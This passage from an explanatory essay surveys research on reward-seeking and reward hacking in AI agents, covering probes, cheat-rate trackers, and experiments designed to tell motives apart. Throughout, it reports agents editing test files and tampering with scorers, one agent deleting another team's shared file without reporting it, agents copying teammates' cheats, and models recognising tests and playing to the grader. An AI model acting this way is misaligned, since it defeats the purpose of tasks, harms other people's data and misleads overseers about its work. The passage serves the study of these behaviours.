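To find this information, the researchers trained a probe, a small extra network that takes the activity of one layer as input and predicts whether the finished answer will earn a reward. They trained it to reduce temporal difference errors, like those in the theory of dopamine, which makes it follow changes within a single answer. A probe trained to match the final reward directly might have learned only which questions are easy.

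A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about likely success. It doesn't by itself show that the model uses this information, let alone that it acts to increase the predicted reward. The CoinRun critic also estimated future reward, but the agent still ran through the wall.

Changing a model's internal activity and observing the effect provides stronger evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation seems to influence its behavior. The drop in reward would be more convincing with evidence that the intervention didn't simply make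 the model less capable.

Such representations can be active even when a model doesn't mention them. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning referred to grading. These signs of awareness don't establish that the model was trying to please the grader.

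### How often current systems cheat

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan regularly tests AI agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and publishes how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

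Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or oversteps a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That agent may have cared only about freeing up space and not thought about a grader at all.

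Cheating rates also depend on the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the researchers suspected that training methods made the difference. Fewer than half of the models called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them about it.

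Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when the instructions forbade it. The overall reduction doesn't show why models cheat, because they learned from the warning both what the people in charge wanted and how the grader would score them. A model that respects instructions and one that seeks reward would both have cheated less.

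A low rate of cheating is equally ambiguous. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by spinning in circles, though it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might consider faking its test results, decide that the grader would notice, and do honest work for that reason, which would earn it a perfect score on Gray Swan's test.

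### Tests that could separate the explanations

Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes some tests but edits the test file instead. It could be seeking reward, if it believes the grader uses the test results. It could want to complete the task, in the sense of making the tests pass, whatever score it gets. Or it could have a habit of editing test files when tests fail, because similar edits earned rewards in training.

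Two changes to the situation would help distinguish these explanations. In the first, the agent learns that the grader will read the program and ignore the tests, though editing the file still makes them pass. In the second, the grader and the agent both run a protected copy of the tests, so editing the file no longer makes them pass.

| What the agent believes | If it seeks reward | If it seeks completion | If it has a habit |
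|---|---|---|---|
| The grader ignores the tests, but editing the file makes them pass | Stops editing | Keeps editing | Keeps editing |
| Editing the file doesn't make the tests pass | Stops editing | Stops editing | Keeps editing |

Real agents may have several of these motives at once, so researchers would have to compare how much the editing rate falls in each situation. A habit might also fade if the agent kept learning from its failures.

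*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments similar to the first of these tests, with groups of agents that shared a record of their work. Some of the experiments varied only whether the record labeled a teammate's cheat as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, but most copied a rejected one too. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to copy a cheat that had just been rejected, so imitation or habit probably explains much of the copying. The agents may also have doubted that the next reviewer would be as strict.

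The agents' cheating extended beyond one particular trick. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again when Vaid gave them a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Seeing one cheat succeed apparently changed what they thought was worth trying or what they considered normal. Either change could happen without a general desire for reward.

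The tests in the table wouldn't show whether a reward-seeking agent wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader without ulterior motives. To check this, researchers could make the agent believe that a high score would lead engineers to modify it. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would still try to score well, while one that wanted to avoid modification would not.

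All of these tests depend on the agent believing what the researchers want it to believe. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test. One stated that it would side with the user because graders would reward that.
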